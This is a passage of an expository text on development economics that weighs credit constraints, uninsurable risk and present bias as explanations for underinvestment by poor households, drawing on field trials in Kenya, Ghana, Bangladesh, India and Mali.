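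Under these rules, people do best by stating exactly what the stove is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $15 to a woman. If she says $10 and the envelope contains $12, she misses a purchase she wanted. If she says $20 and the envelope contains $18, she must pay $3 more than the stove is worth to her. Everyone practised first with soap and hand lotion. The method also helped to measure the savings, because chance decided which of two people who stated the same price got a stove.

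The researchers divided people at random into three groups for credit. One group had to pay at once, and the other two could pay over three months, in weekly or monthly instalments, at 1.16 percent interest a month. Each of these groups was then split at random into three for attention:

- The first received a standard leaflet and heard how much money the stove's maker claimed it would save them.
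- The second also received text messages about their charcoal spending for a month. They then wrote down their expected savings for each week of the coming year and what they would do with the money, and had five minutes to think it over.
- The third did all of this and also saw what they would have to pay in each period, set against the savings.

A person might refuse to buy only because she has no cash on the day a seller calls. To make this less likely, field officers told everyone about the sale a month in advance and advised them to have the money ready. Those without a loan also had 12 hours to pay after stating their price. If the loan still had an effect, that would suggest a shortage of money that a month's notice could not fix.

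### What the loan and the reminders did

| | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| No loan, leaflet only | $12.12 |
| Effect of offering a loan | +$12.54 |
| Effect of drawing attention to savings | +$0.44, not significant |
| Change in the loan's effect when people saw the repayments | −$4.19 |
| Effect of weekly instead of monthly instalments | +$1.03, not significant |

Without a loan, people would pay only about a twentieth of what the stove would save them. The loan doubled the amount they would pay to about $25, roughly what the stove saves in the three months before the loan falls due. Drawing attention to the savings made no difference, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than $1.70.

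People already had information about the stove, so this does not mean that the information was unimportant. Before the trial, 98 percent had heard of the stove, and even those who received only the leaflet learned what it was supposed to save them. On average they expected to save $89 in the next year, which was less than the true figure of about $119 but enough to recover the shop price in under six months. The result shows that people who know about a product do not necessarily buy it when they think harder about its benefits. It provides little evidence about products whose benefits people do not know.

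Seeing the repayments cut the loan's effect on willingness to pay by about a third, so some people had found credit attractive partly because they gave too little thought to paying it back. For them, a credit constraint does not fully explain the higher willingness to pay.

The loan may also have raised willingness to pay because some borrowers did not intend to repay it and could safely name a high price. People who missed their payments only had to return the stove, and field officers could not find most of those who had paid nothing. On average, borrowers repaid 72 percent. Berkouwer and Dean made several corrections for default. Under the harshest, which assumes that everyone who fell short had planned to, the loan raises willingness to pay by only $4.52. But the median borrower repaid 98 percent, and most people who defaulted had first made some payments, which suggests that many ran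 into trouble later.

Default also helps explain why no shop offered such loans. A lender would need to charge about 40 percent interest over three months to cover these losses. People who had drawn higher prices also repaid less, and Berkouwer and Dean estimate that no interest rate would let a lender break even on a stove costing more than $15. They favour a subsidy instead. If the stove cost $10, the share of people willing to buy one without a loan would rise from under 1 percent to 54.5 percent. As with the scholarships in Ghana, this response to a lower price would not show that people lacked credit.

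### Could impatience explain a price of $12?

Berkouwer and Dean argue that no plausible rate of discounting alone would make the stove worth only $12. To someone with a δ of 0.9 a year, two years of savings are worth $214 today. For present bias to reduce this to $12, β would have to be about 0.06. Even a β of 0.5, which is a strong bias, would leave the stove worth $107.

Ordinary impatience would have to be just as extreme. A person who discounts at a constant rate would need a weekly δ of about 0.84, which makes a dollar due in a year worth about a hundredth of a cent. Berkouwer and Dean also considered preferences from an earlier experiment that are much less patient than their benchmark, with a weekly δ of 0.942 and a β of 0.924. Someone with these preferences values a dollar due in a year at 4 cents, yet should still pay about $34 for the stove.

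The argument shows that discounting can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. The argument assumes that a buyer can find the money without giving up anything urgent. Someone who is short of cash and somewhat present-biased could arrive at $12 with a β much closer to 1.

Berkouwer and Dean tried to measure present bias directly. On the first visit, people decided how to divide tedious tasks between two later dates, and on the second visit they could change their minds. The researchers classed the 57 percent who then put off more of the work as time-inconsistent. The loan raised willingness to pay by $10.66 among the others and by about $4.60 more than that among the time-inconsistent group, as one would expect if present-biased people like to postpone costs.

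But the measure is poor. When the trade-off between earlier and later tasks changed, many people barely changed their choices, and some changed them in the wrong direction, which suggests that they did not understand the exercise. A person may also put off work because she is unusually busy that day. Berkouwer and Dean call the result only suggestive. Offering people a commitment device, as researchers have done with hypertension patients, is a more direct test.

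### What a shortage of credit leaves unexplained

Even with the loan, only 7 percent of people would have paid the shop price of $40. The instalments would have come to about $14 a month, while the stove saved about $10. A household would have been about $4 a month worse off for three months, or $6 if the stove saved only as much as people expected, and then about $10 a month better off for the next 21 months. Berkouwer and Dean think a longer loan would have persuaded more people, and they are probably right, because the savings could then have covered the instalments. But the median household earned about $150 a month, so it is hard to see how a lack of credit alone could have made $4 to $6 a month unaffordable.

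People who stood to save more were also not willing to pay more for the stove, even when they could borrow. If credit were the only obstacle, borrowers who burned a lot of charcoal should have offered more than those who burned little. Berkouwer and Dean suggest that people knew roughly what the stove saved on average but not how much their own savings would differ from that. If so, they lacked knowledge that the attention exercise did not give them, even though it asked them to work out their own savings.

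Only 4.5 percent of the participants who left without a stove had bought one a year later, although the company had by then released a smaller model for $30. Someone who was only temporarily short of cash could have saved that much in a year by putting aside 60 cents a week.

The median participant already had $30 in savings, more than twice what the average person would pay for the stove without a loan, though some of it may have been locked up in savings groups. Families may have kept this money in case a child fell ill or work ran out. Berkouwer and Dean similarly note that the median participant could borrow only $10 at short notice, and that using it for a stove would have left nothing for an emergency.

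## How much underinvestment comes from risk that people cannot insure?

A family may be sensible to keep its last $30 for an emergency rather than put it into a good investment, because a bad outcome can hurt a poor household far more than a good one helps it. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, studied this problem among farm labourers in northern Bangladesh who could look for work in a city during the hungry season before the rice harvest.

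Suppose a household spends 700 taka per person a month when everyone stays home. It needs 250 per person to survive, which buys about 600 calories a day. If one member goes to the city, they have an even chance of finding work, which adds 550 per person. Otherwise, the fare and lost wages cost the household 250 per person. On average, going raises spending from 700 to 850 per person.

Let satisfaction be u(c) = ln(c − 250), where c is spending. This function is concave, so each extra taka adds less satisfaction than the one before, and satisfaction falls without limit as spending approaches the survival level. Staying gives ln 450, or 6.109. Going gives ½ ln 1,000 + ½ ln 200, or 6.103, so the household narrowly refuses. A household that spends 600 refuses by a wide margin, while one that spends 1,000 goes. The poorest households turn down the trip even though its average payoff is the same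 for every household.

Insurance could solve this, as with the water pump. A contract that pays 250 per person after a failed trip and costs 250 after a successful one would leave the household with at least 700.

### Cash and rainfall insurance in Ghana

In northern Ghana, Karlan and colleagues tested whether insurance makes farmers invest more. In their first lottery, in 2009, 117 of the 502 households received cash, 135 received free rainfall insurance, 95 received both and 155 received neither. The cash came to $85 an acre, or about $420 per farmer. The insurance was worth $47 an acre on average and could pay out about $145 an acre, roughly the value of a whole crop.

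The insurance paid out when a nearby rain gauge recorded too many wet or dry days, whatever happened on the farmer's land. Farmers therefore could not collect more by neglecting their crops, but they could lose a crop and receive nothing if the gauge showed normal rain. Economists call this mismatch basis risk.

A year later, the researchers gave cash to a new group and sold insurance at prices they set by lottery. The results combine both years.

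| | Farmers with neither | Effect of insurance | Effect of cash | Effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total farm spending | $2,058 | +$266 | +$2 | +$338 |
| Fertiliser and other chemicals | $158 | +$38 | +$56 | +$104 |
| Acres cultivated | 5.9 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Value of harvest | $1,177 | +$104, not significant | +$65, not significant | +$234 |

Total spending includes the family's own labour, valued at local wages.

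Karlan and colleagues conclude that risk was the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle whose removal changes behaviour. Their main evidence comes from farmers who received only insurance, which promised money if the weather was bad but gave them none at planting time. If a lack of cash or credit had been holding these farmers back, they could not have spent more, and the researchers' model predicts that they would have spent less. Instead, they found the resources to farm another acre. The researchers also found that farmers who received cash did not raise their total spending.

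The insured farmers planted more land, and farmers decide how much to plant before any payout. In July 2009, 171 of the insured farmers received an average of $350, which may have paid for some of the later work that season.

The estimate that cash raised spending by $2 is so imprecise that it is consistent with an increase of as much as $290, which is more than insurance achieved. Cash also clearly raised spending on fertiliser. The trial is therefore good evidence that risk held farmers back, but weaker evidence that a shortage of cash did not. After the harvest, farmers who had received cash owned $606 more in livestock and grain than those who received nothing, so it seems that many kept the money as a buffer.

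It is also unclear how much profit the uninsured farmers were missing. The insured farmers' extra harvest was worth less than their extra spending, whether or not they also received cash. This may be because the spending includes family labour valued at local wages, which overstate what that labour could have earned elsewhere. Karlan and colleagues also estimate that insurance lowered the value of the harvest by $127 when 600 millimetres of rain fell and raised it by $344 when 900 millimetres fell. Insured farmers had moved into maize, which needs rain, and out of work that did not depend on it. Two seasons are too few to show what this shift earns on average.

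Insured families were less likely to miss meals, and 40 to 50 percent of farmers bought the insurance when its price equaled the average payout. But an insurer has to charge more than that to cover its own costs, and few farmers bought at the highest prices. Lack of trust also limited demand, which rose after farmers or their friends had received a payout and fell among those who had bought insurance and then had good rain. Insurance against rare disasters seldom pays out, so farmers have few chances to learn that it works.

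Risk and credit overlap here because a farmer who could borrow after a drought would need insurance less. The median harvest was worth $950, while livestock and stored grain averaged $880, so a drought could cost a farmer about as much as all their reserves. Some loans address both problems. In *Repayment Flexibility and Risk Taking*, Battaglia, Gulesci and Madestam (2023) gave borrowers in Bangladesh the option to delay up to two monthly repayments. This leaves more money to invest at the start and also protects the borrower in a bad month. If such a loan raises investment, the increase alone does not show whether the extra money or the protection mattered.

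### A bus fare in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi trial took place in Rangpur, where farm labourers have little work between planting and harvest. Incomes fall by 50 to 60 percent in these months, just as rice becomes more expensive. In August 2008 Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned 100 villages to four groups and made offers to 19 poor households in each village outside the control group.

| Offer | Villages | Households that sent a migrant |
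|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 36.0% |
| Information on jobs and wages in four places | 16 | 35.9% |
| The same information and 600 taka in cash | 37 | 59.0% |
| The same information and an interest-free loan of 600 taka | 31 | 56.8% |

Households could keep the cash or the loan only if someone migrated. The 600 taka, about $8.50, covered a return bus ticket. Migrants could get another 200 taka by reporting to the researchers after they arrived.

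The information made no difference, so either people already knew about the jobs or they did not believe what they heard. The cash and the loan each led more than a fifth of households to send someone. In these households, the trip raised spending by the family members who stayed behind by 30 to 35 percent, and each of them ate 550 to 700 more calories a day.

The loan worked as well as a gift, even though a loan normally leaves the borrower to bear the risk. The lenders were dealing with very poor people in a hungry season, and borrowers could expect leniency if the trip failed. Eventually, 80 percent repaid. In the calculation above, 600 taka is 150 for each of four household members. If the household repays only after a successful trip, it has 600 per person after a failure instead of 450, and going now gives 6.383, well above the 6.109 from staying. A gift raises the figure only to 6.453,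 because the additional 150 per person comes after a success, when the household needs it least.

The effect continued without a new offer. A year later, 46.7 percent of households in the cash and loan villages sent a migrant, compared with 37.5 percent in the other two groups. In 2011 the figures were 39 and 32 percent. About half of the households that had sent a migrant because of the offer did so again.

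Bryan and colleagues think that a first trip teaches people something they cannot learn any other way. Migrating in 2008 made a household more likely to go in 2009, but having friends who migrated in 2008 did not. Many migrants pull rickshaws, which requires a garage owner to trust a stranger with a valuable vehicle. Of the 2011 migrants who had received an offer in 2008, 60 percent returned to a previous employer. The risk therefore lies mostly in the first trip, and a household too poor to risk one failed trip never finds out whether it would succeed.

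### Loans with and without conditions

In 2011 the researchers tested this explanation by offering three new interest-free loans of 800 taka. The first required someone to migrate. The second had the same condition, but the amount due depended on rainfall in Bogra, a popular destination, because heavy rain stops building work and keeps rickshaw passengers at home. The third had no conditions.

| Offer in 2011 | Effect on share of households migrating |
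|---|---|
| Loan for migrants only | +15.6 points |
| Loan for migrants only, with rainfall insurance | +13.9 points |
| Loan without conditions | +9.9 points, not significant |

If households wanted to go and lacked only the fare, a loan without conditions should have worked as well as the others. Bryan and colleagues take its smaller effect as evidence against a simple shortage of cash. But only 15 villages received each of the two uninsured loans, and a gap of about six points could easily be due to chance. A condition might also help a present-biased household by keeping it from spending the money on something else.

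The insured loan did not raise migration more than the ordinary conditional loan did, perhaps because borrowers already expected leniency. A better test is whether the insurance appealed more to people it protected better, namely households assigned to Bogra in 2008. The insured loan raised migration by 30 percentage points among these households and by 8 points among others. This fits the idea that people feared a bad trip, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

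### Why didn't households save for the trip?

Bryan and colleagues then raised a serious objection to their own explanation. On average the households held 745 taka in cash, more than the bus fare, though about half of the poorest had no savings. Incomes also varied a lot from season to season. A household that could not risk a trip in a bad year should have been able to try one in a better year, or to save for it.

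Future gains make staying at home harder to explain. In the earlier calculation, the household that spends 700 loses only 0.006 units of satisfaction by going. But a household that succeeds can return to the same employer next season, which would raise its satisfaction by 0.80. An even chance of that is worth 0.40, so a household that looks just one season ahead should go.

To see how much fear of risk would explain the data, Bryan and colleagues used a more general function:

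u(c) = (c − s)^(1−σ) / (1 − σ)

Here s is the survival level and σ measures how strongly the household dislikes risk. The logarithm used above is the case σ = 1. In their model, households have two chances a year to migrate, can save, and learn from one trip whether they are good at migrating.

If the researchers ignore that households may have saved for a trip or already made one, a σ of about 1.5 implies that the offer would persuade around 20 percent of households, close to what happened. Once they let households save and try migrating over the previous four years, σ has to be about 11 to match that response. If households have had ten years, even 20 is too low, because nearly all of them would already have tried migrating. A household with σ = 20 would reject a bet with even chances of doubling the part of its spending above the survival level or losing 4 percent of that part.

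People this cautious would also save much more than the households did. At σ = 10 the model predicts savings of nearly 5,000 taka, while the households held about 1,085 taka in cash and other easily sold assets. No single value of σ explains both their savings and their response to the offer.

Something besides risk must therefore have kept people at home. Bryan and colleagues doubt that it was pessimism, since people who migrated because of the offer were no more surprised by the trip than other migrants were. A strong dislike of city life would explain why people stayed, but not why $8.50 changed their minds. The model does fit if households neither save nor consider anything beyond the current season. Present bias or the lack of a safe place to keep money might explain such behaviour, but the trial collected too little data to distinguish between them. It is also unclear why poor people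 in places other than Rangpur do not save for profitable investments.

Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2023) read the same trial differently in *The Welfare Effects of Encouraging Rural–Urban Migration*. They fitted a richer model to its results and concluded that the subsidy helped mainly by insuring vulnerable households, not by relaxing credit constraints. In this view, work in the city is a kind of insurance for families whose income at home has collapsed. In VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), the programme's researchers and managers similarly report that migrants prefer to live at home if they can, and that the fare becomes an obstacle after a run of bad luck has used up a family's savings. If so, many of the families who stay at home in an ordinary year are not underinvesting, and they go without something valuable only in their worst years.

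### What happened when the programme grew

A second trial in 2014 had even larger effects than the first, and the charity Evidence Action expanded the programme under the name No Lean Season. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the results declined sharply as the programme grew.

| Year | Households eligible for an offer | Effect on share of households migrating |
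|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | +22 points |
| 2014 | 5,764 | +25 points, or +40 where most poor households got an offer |
| 2017, original districts | 158,014 in all districts | +4 points, not significant |
| 2018, original districts | 143,721 in all districts | +12 points |
| 2018, new districts | included above | None |

Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018) reported in *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* that the programme had no detectable effect on calories, food spending or income in 2017 either. They suggested several possible reasons, including severe floods that year, but considered the evidence for each weak.

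Mitchell and colleagues later put much of the blame on how the lender ran the programme. It judged its loan officers by how many migration loans they made. The easiest loans to make were to people who already planned to migrate, but those loans do not increase migration. In 2018 only a little over half of eligible households remembered an offer, and those most likely to migrate anyway were also the most likely to remember one. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching these households as those who would migrate only with a loan.

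About 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and migrated in 2018, the same share as in 2008. Most of the 2018 migrants would have gone anyway, but this was visible only in a comparison with villages that had no programme, not in the lender's own records.

If this account is right, the weak results provide little evidence about why households stay at home, because the offer did not reach many of the people it might have persuaded. The account fits the original districts better than the new ones, where the offer had no effect even though households looked similar in the data. Mitchell and colleagues do not explain this difference. The claim that more than a fifth of poor households pass up a profitable trip therefore has good support in two districts and very little elsewhere.

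Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019. Its statement, *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, gives two reasons: the 2017 results, and the end of Evidence Action's relationship with its local partner after bribery allegations that an investigation could not confirm. The statement also describes an accident in January 2019, when a truck fell onto a shelter at a brick kiln while migrants slept inside. Thirteen people died, five of them from households in the programme. Surveys of spending and calories do not measure such dangers, but a family may well consider them before sending someone away.

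### Does risk keep children out of school?

Schooling can also fail to pay off. A pupil may drop out, or may graduate without getting the job that made school seem worthwhile, as many of the Ghanaian students did.

Debt makes failure worse because the student must repay the loan even without a diploma. Suppose a worker without a diploma earns 3,000 a month and one with a diploma earns 4,200. A student has an even chance of finishing and would have to repay 500 a month on a loan for the fees. Leaving aside wages lost while studying, borrowing leaves the student with 3,700 or 2,500, an average of 3,100, so it pays slightly better than not studying. But if the student needs 1,500 a month to live on and satisfaction is ln(c − 1,500), where c is monthly income after repayment, borrowing gives an average satisfaction of 7.302 and not studying gives 7.313. The student therefore refuses the loan,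 and an economist might wrongly conclude that credit was never the obstacle.

Suppose instead that graduates repay 1,000 a month and those who fail repay nothing. The lender still receives 500 on average, while the student keeps 3,200 after graduating or 3,000 after failing, and so cannot lose. This is an income-contingent loan, whose repayments depend on what the borrower earns. Milton Friedman suggested a private version in 1955, in which investors would pay for a student's training in return for a share of later earnings, much as shareholders own part of a company.

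Income-share contracts are hard to sell because students know more about their prospects than investors do. Suppose half of all students will earn 8,000 a month and half 4,000, and an investor needs an average of 300 a month from each. A 5 percent share brings in 400 from each high earner and 200 from each low earner, so the investor breaks even. But students who expect to earn 8,000 would pay less with an ordinary loan at 300 a month. Once they leave, the investor has to charge the others 7.5 percent, and the contract no longer spreads risk between high and low earners. Graduates who have sold a share of their income also have less reason to earn more, and investors may struggle to find out what they earn.

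Governments can do better because they can collect repayments through the tax system and cover losses from public funds. Australia has done this since 1989, and the cheaper of Chile's two student loans worked in a similar way. These loans protect graduates from repayments they cannot afford, but do not return the wages they gave up to study.

In Chile, the more expensive loan offered no such protection but still raised enrolment among the poorest, which is also some evidence that students will borrow without it. But many who took that loan defaulted, so they may have had some informal insurance, like the migrants in Bangladesh.

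Few studies measure how risky schooling looks to the people deciding on it, but the Mexican survey that Attanasio and Kaufmann used does. A young person might expect to earn between 2,000 and 6,000 pesos, with an even chance of earning more than the midpoint. If the likelihood rises steadily from each end of that range to the middle, the standard deviation is about 816 pesos. With logarithmic utility, this person would give up only about 2 percent of expected earnings to remove the risk, or about 4 percent if the first 1,500 pesos are needed for survival.

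Uncertainty of this size could hardly outweigh a 40 percent gain in pay. But the survey question covers only earnings in a job, not the chance of failing the course or finding no work, which may worry a poor family more. Risk could also help explain why poorer Mexican students needed a higher expected return to go to college, since a family near subsistence needs a larger average gain to accept the same risk.

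Risk can also be a reason to stay in school. A pupil who does badly can leave after a year without paying for the rest of the course, and a diploma may lead to steadier work. A cautious family might therefore want more schooling than a less cautious one, and insurance could reduce the amount it wants.

None of the schooling trials in the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Ghana or Chile insured families against these outcomes. The closest evidence comes from Karlan and colleagues' study of farmers, whose insurance covered the family's income but not the child's prospects. Insured families spent no more on school than the $115 a year other families spent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of about $30.

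## Can present bias be told apart from a shortage of cash?

The Bangladeshi labourers could have saved for a bus ticket in a better season, but many did not travel until someone offered them the fare. Present bias would explain this, because people who overvalue the present tend to spend what they have. Repeated emergencies that used up their savings would explain it too. Either way, the labourers have no cash when a good investment comes along, so we cannot tell which explanation is right just from the fact that they didn't travel.

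### Fertiliser at harvest time

The best case for present bias comes from maize farmers in Busia, in western Kenya. In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011) estimate that half a teaspoon of fertiliser per plant, applied when the maize is knee-high, costs about $20 an acre and adds about $25 to the harvest. After allowing for extra labour, the annual return is 52 to 85 percent. Yet only 29 percent of the farmers had used fertiliser in either of the two previous seasons.

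When interviewers asked farmers why they did not use fertiliser, 79 percent said they did not have enough money, and fewer than 2 percent said it was unprofitable. But shops sell fertiliser by the kilogram, and even poor farmers have some money or maize just after a harvest. Among farmers who took part in demonstration trials, 98 percent planned to use fertiliser the next season, but only 36 percent did. Nearly everyone who used it bought it at the last moment, months after the harvest.

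Duflo and colleagues think that many farmers procrastinate. To buy fertiliser, a farmer has to travel to town and decide what kind to get and how much. A farmer who feels patient after the harvest keeps the money and plans to make the trip later, expecting to be just as patient then. If the farmer has become impatient by that time, they spend the money on something else.

If this is right, a small push at harvest time should do as much as a large discount later. To test this, field officers visited a randomly chosen group of farmers just after the harvest and offered them fertiliser at the normal price with free delivery, worth about 5 percent of a typical purchase. Farmers had to decide on the spot and could pay in maize. Other groups received offers two to four months later, when the crop needed fertiliser.

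| Offer in the second season | Effect on share of farmers using fertiliser |
|---|---|
| Free delivery, just after harvest | +16.5 points |
| Free delivery, on a date the farmer chose before harvest | +20.7 points |
| Free delivery, when the crop needed fertiliser | +9.6 points, not significant |
| Half price and free delivery, when the crop needed fertiliser | +14.2 points |

About a quarter of farmers without an offer used fertiliser. Free delivery at harvest raised use at least as much as halving the price later. It also seems to have raised use more than free delivery later, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100.

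Of the farmers who chose their own date, 44 percent asked the officer to come right after the harvest. A patient farmer with any profitable use for the money should instead ask for a late visit, use the money in the meantime and buy fertiliser when it is needed. People might choose an early visit if they doubted that they would still have the money later.

Farmers may also have bought fertiliser to protect their savings, since cash in the house can go to a relative in need or a sick child, and fertiliser is harder to give away. To test this, the officers first offered to buy maize from some farmers at a good price. Cash is easier to lose than maize, so if the explanation were right, these farmers should have been keener to buy fertiliser. 41 percent of them bought some, compared with 38 percent of the others. This is some evidence against the explanation, but only half of the farmers sold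 any maize, which weakens the test.

Fertiliser use fell back to its old level once the programme ended. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence against lack of credit or knowledge as the explanation, since one good season should have left farmers richer or better informed. But the average buyer spent only $1.92. By the researchers' estimates, this would have earned at most about 50 cents by the end of the season, too little to relieve anyone's shortage of cash.

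The researchers also fitted a model in which 14 percent of farmers are always patient, 17 percent are always impatient and 69 percent vary, being patient 38 percent of the time. Without help, a farmer who varies must be patient twice, once to save the money and once to spend it on fertiliser, and the chance of that is 0.38 × 0.38, or 14 percent. With an offer at harvest, being patient once is enough. The model predicts that 24 percent of farmers use fertiliser without the offer and 40 percent with it. These two figures match the data because the researchers fitted the model to them, but it also predicts that 60 percent of farmers will use none in three seasons, close to the actual 57 percent. It is less accurate for farmers who chose their own date, predicting that 35 percent would use fertiliser when 47 percent did.

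The present bias in this account need not be extreme. Fertiliser earns only 15 to 23 percent over a season, so a β of about 0.8 is enough to deter an impatient farmer. The Nairobi cookstove was so profitable that bias alone would have had to be enormous to keep people from buying it. But fertiliser's modest return also allows a simpler explanation. If many farmers expected to gain almost nothing, a 5 percent saving might have persuaded them to buy even if they had no present bias. Such low expectations would have been understandable, since a full teaspoon per plant loses money, and the government's recommended package of hybrid seed and fertiliser had low or even negative returns on farmers' own plots.

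### School leavers and hand-washing

The economist Philip Oreopoulos made a similar argument about schooling in 2007. Teenagers who had to stay in school longer after the law changed went on to earn more, and Oreopoulos suggested that many early leavers ignore the future or discount it heavily. Because the law rather than ambition kept these pupils in school, the comparison is good evidence that they gained from staying. But it does not show why they would otherwise have left. A pupil who needed a wage at once, or who underestimated how much schooling raises earnings, as the Dominican boys did, would also have left early.

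*Explaining environmental health behaviors* (Atmadja, Sills and colleagues, 2017) tried to measure impatience itself, using a survey of over 10,000 rural households in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Interviewers asked people to choose between imaginary gifts, such as 1,000 rupees now or 2,000 rupees in a year. The estimated discount rate averaged 16.7 percent a month, which compounds to more than 500 percent a year.

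People with lower discount rates took better care of their health. A rate 10 percentage points lower was associated with a 14 percent higher chance of owning a bed net, a 14 percent higher chance of having a latrine and a 23 percent higher chance of cooking with clean fuel. It was also associated with a 6 percent higher chance of washing hands both before eating and after defecation, which takes more effort than money. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for wealth, education and access to credit.

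That adjustment offers only limited reassurance. Over half of the respondents always took the earlier gift and a fifth always took the later one, so their answers gave only an upper or a lower bound on their discount rates. Atmadja and colleagues therefore predicted everyone's rate from characteristics such as age, sex, wealth and whether they could get a formal loan. A high predicted rate can mean just that a household is poor and cannot borrow. The researchers found much the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without wealth and credit as predictors. But the prediction then relied mainly on age and sex, and also on numeracy and district, all of which may affect hygiene for reasons unrelated to patience. The survey was also designed around a constant discount rate, so even a perfect measure would have captured general impatience rather than present bias.

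### Patients who paid for visits and stayed away

Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, tested present bias more directly with a trial in rural Punjab, India. They studied 1,725 adults who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. Such patients should see a doctor every two months, but the condition has few everyday symptoms, so visits are easy to put off. A doctor held a weekly clinic in each village and charged 30 rupees, roughly an hour's pay.

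Some patients could buy a commitment contract for three visits in six months. Buyers paid 135 rupees in advance, 90 in fees and 45 as a deposit, and got 15 rupees of the deposit back at each visit. Other patients could choose their own deposit, including zero. A lottery also gave half of all patients half-price visits.

| Offer | Bought a contract | Made at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | – | 8.9% |
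| Contract with fixed deposit | 14% | 9.5% |
| Contract with chosen deposit | 14% | 9.9% |
| Half price, no contract | – | 14.5% |
| Half price, contract with fixed deposit | 26% | 13.7% in the two half-price contract groups |
| Half price, contract with chosen deposit | 39% | (as above) |

The contracts did not raise attendance. Depending on the group, 62 to 77 percent of those who bought one never saw the doctor and lost their money.

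Bai and colleagues think many of these patients were partly naive, meaning they knew they were present-biased but underestimated how much. A patient who knew the full extent of their bias would have bought a contract only if it was strong enough to work.

Suppose a patient values the health benefit of a visit at 90 rupees and the trouble of going at 50. The fee brings the total to 80, so the patient wants to go. But the patient expects to have a β of 0.8 on the day, which will make the benefit feel worth only 72, less than 80. With the contract, the patient has already paid the fee and the clinic returns 15 rupees, so the total on the day will be only 35. The patient expects to go and buys the contract. On the day, β turns out to be 0.365, so the benefit feels worth only 33, less than 35, and the patient stays at home.

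These values of β are close to the averages that Bai and colleagues estimated, 0.795 for what patients expected and 0.365 for how they behaved. They concede that the second figure is arguably too low. In interviews afterwards, 12 percent of buyers said they had signed up partly because of persuasion or social pressure. Others may have been briefly alarmed about their blood pressure and then lost interest. Forgetting and distance are less likely explanations, because home visits to remind patients had no effect and two-thirds of patients lived within a kilometre of the clinic.

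A shortage of cash explains these missed visits less easily than it explains a failure to buy a bed net, because the buyers had already paid and would receive money for coming. It could still be the reason, since the fee did not cover medicines or tests, and someone who could not afford medicine may have seen little point in getting a prescription.

The trial also shows that present bias is hard to detect with commitment devices. People who don't know they are biased turn the devices down, and people who partly know may buy ones that are too weak, which can leave them worse off. Patients lost money under the fixed contract at full price, and each completed visit would have had to be worth at least 115 rupees to them to make up for the loss.

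### When patience makes no difference

Present bias need not stop a purchase that pays off in money if the buyer can borrow easily. The economist Irving Fisher showed that patience doesn't affect what people invest in if they can borrow and save freely at a single interest rate.

At 10 percent interest, the water pump's ten yearly payments of 30 are worth 184 today, so a bank could lend the farmer 184 and collect the payments as they arrive. The farmer pays 100 for the pump and has 84 left. An impatient farmer can spend the 84 on a feast and a patient one can save it, but both buy the pump because it leaves them better off. Their patience affects only when they spend the profit. Economists call this result Fisher separation, because the decision to invest is separate from the decision about when to spend.

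Present bias can therefore hold back an investment only if credit is limited or expensive, or if the investment takes effort. A loan lets people delay payment, but they still have to make the trip to town or spend the morning at the clinic now. The Indian patients had to make this kind of effort, and so did the Kenyan farmers, who also had limited credit. For investments that require only money, present bias and credit constraints are not really rival explanations, because the bias reduces investment only when people can't borrow freely and cheaply.

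This makes it hard to interpret how farmers respond when a lender arrives. The farmer with β = 0.5 has 100 in cash but won't spend it on the pump, because the benefits feel worth only 87.9. A lender then offers to pay for the pump in return for 111.1 next year. At δ = 0.9, that repayment is worth 100 today to someone without present bias, but β halves it to 50. Buying the pump on credit is therefore worth 87.9 − 50 = 37.9 to the farmer, who accepts the loan.

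A patient farmer who has no cash and a present-biased farmer who has some may both accept a loan, so accepting it doesn't show that a farmer was short of money. Loans doubled what people in Nairobi would pay for a cookstove, but some of the increase could have come from people who had the money and preferred to pay later. Tarozzi and colleagues looked for this effect among buyers of bed nets in Orissa and did not find it, but their test relied on a survey measure of present bias, and such measures have problems too.

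### Impatience that comes from an empty purse

Researchers usually measure impatience by asking people to choose between money now and more money later. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, imagine two people who each earn 3 this year and 3 next year and can borrow without interest. The patient one spends 3 in each year. The other, who values next year half as much as this year, borrows 1 and spends 4 now and 2 later. Fisher's argument implies that both should choose 1.1 next year over 1 today, since either can borrow in the meantime. Their answers reflect the interest rate they face and do not show which of them is impatient.

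When people cannot borrow freely, their choices between money now and money later depend partly on how badly they need cash that day. A mother who needs medicine for a sick child might take 150 francs today rather than 300 next week. When the interviewer asks her to choose between next week and the week after, she is happy to wait for the larger sum, because she expects to need the money less by then. Her answers look just like present bias, even though she has no self-control problem.

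Dean and Sautmann looked for this effect in 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali. For three weeks, household heads chose between an immediate payment of 50 to 400 francs and 300 francs (about $0.60) a week later. On average they treated a franc today as worth about 4.7 francs next week. This figure was about 0.3 higher in weeks when the household had suffered an illness, a theft or a similar misfortune. It fell by about 0.4 for each extra $100 of income from sources the household could hardly influence, such as rent or the repayment of a loan. It also fell when households saved more.

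None of these events should have changed people's answers if they had treated the experiment as separate from the rest of their lives, or if they could have borrowed freely. Another possible explanation is that their patience varied from week to week, leading them to earn and spend differently. But then their answers should have been most closely related to income they could control, such as wages, and Dean and Sautmann found the opposite.

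These effects were modest, however. A misfortune raised measured impatience by about a fifth of the usual week-to-week variation in a household's impatience, and $100 is three times the median household's weekly earnings. Most of the 4.7 figure must have other causes. Nearly a quarter of the household heads took the earlier payment every time, and some may have doubted that the interviewer would come back.

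The households in Bamako were also about as impatient when choosing between next week and the week after as when choosing between today and next week, so on average they showed no sign of present bias. Dean and Sautmann show that the households could still have been present-biased, because uncertainty about future income and needs can hide it.

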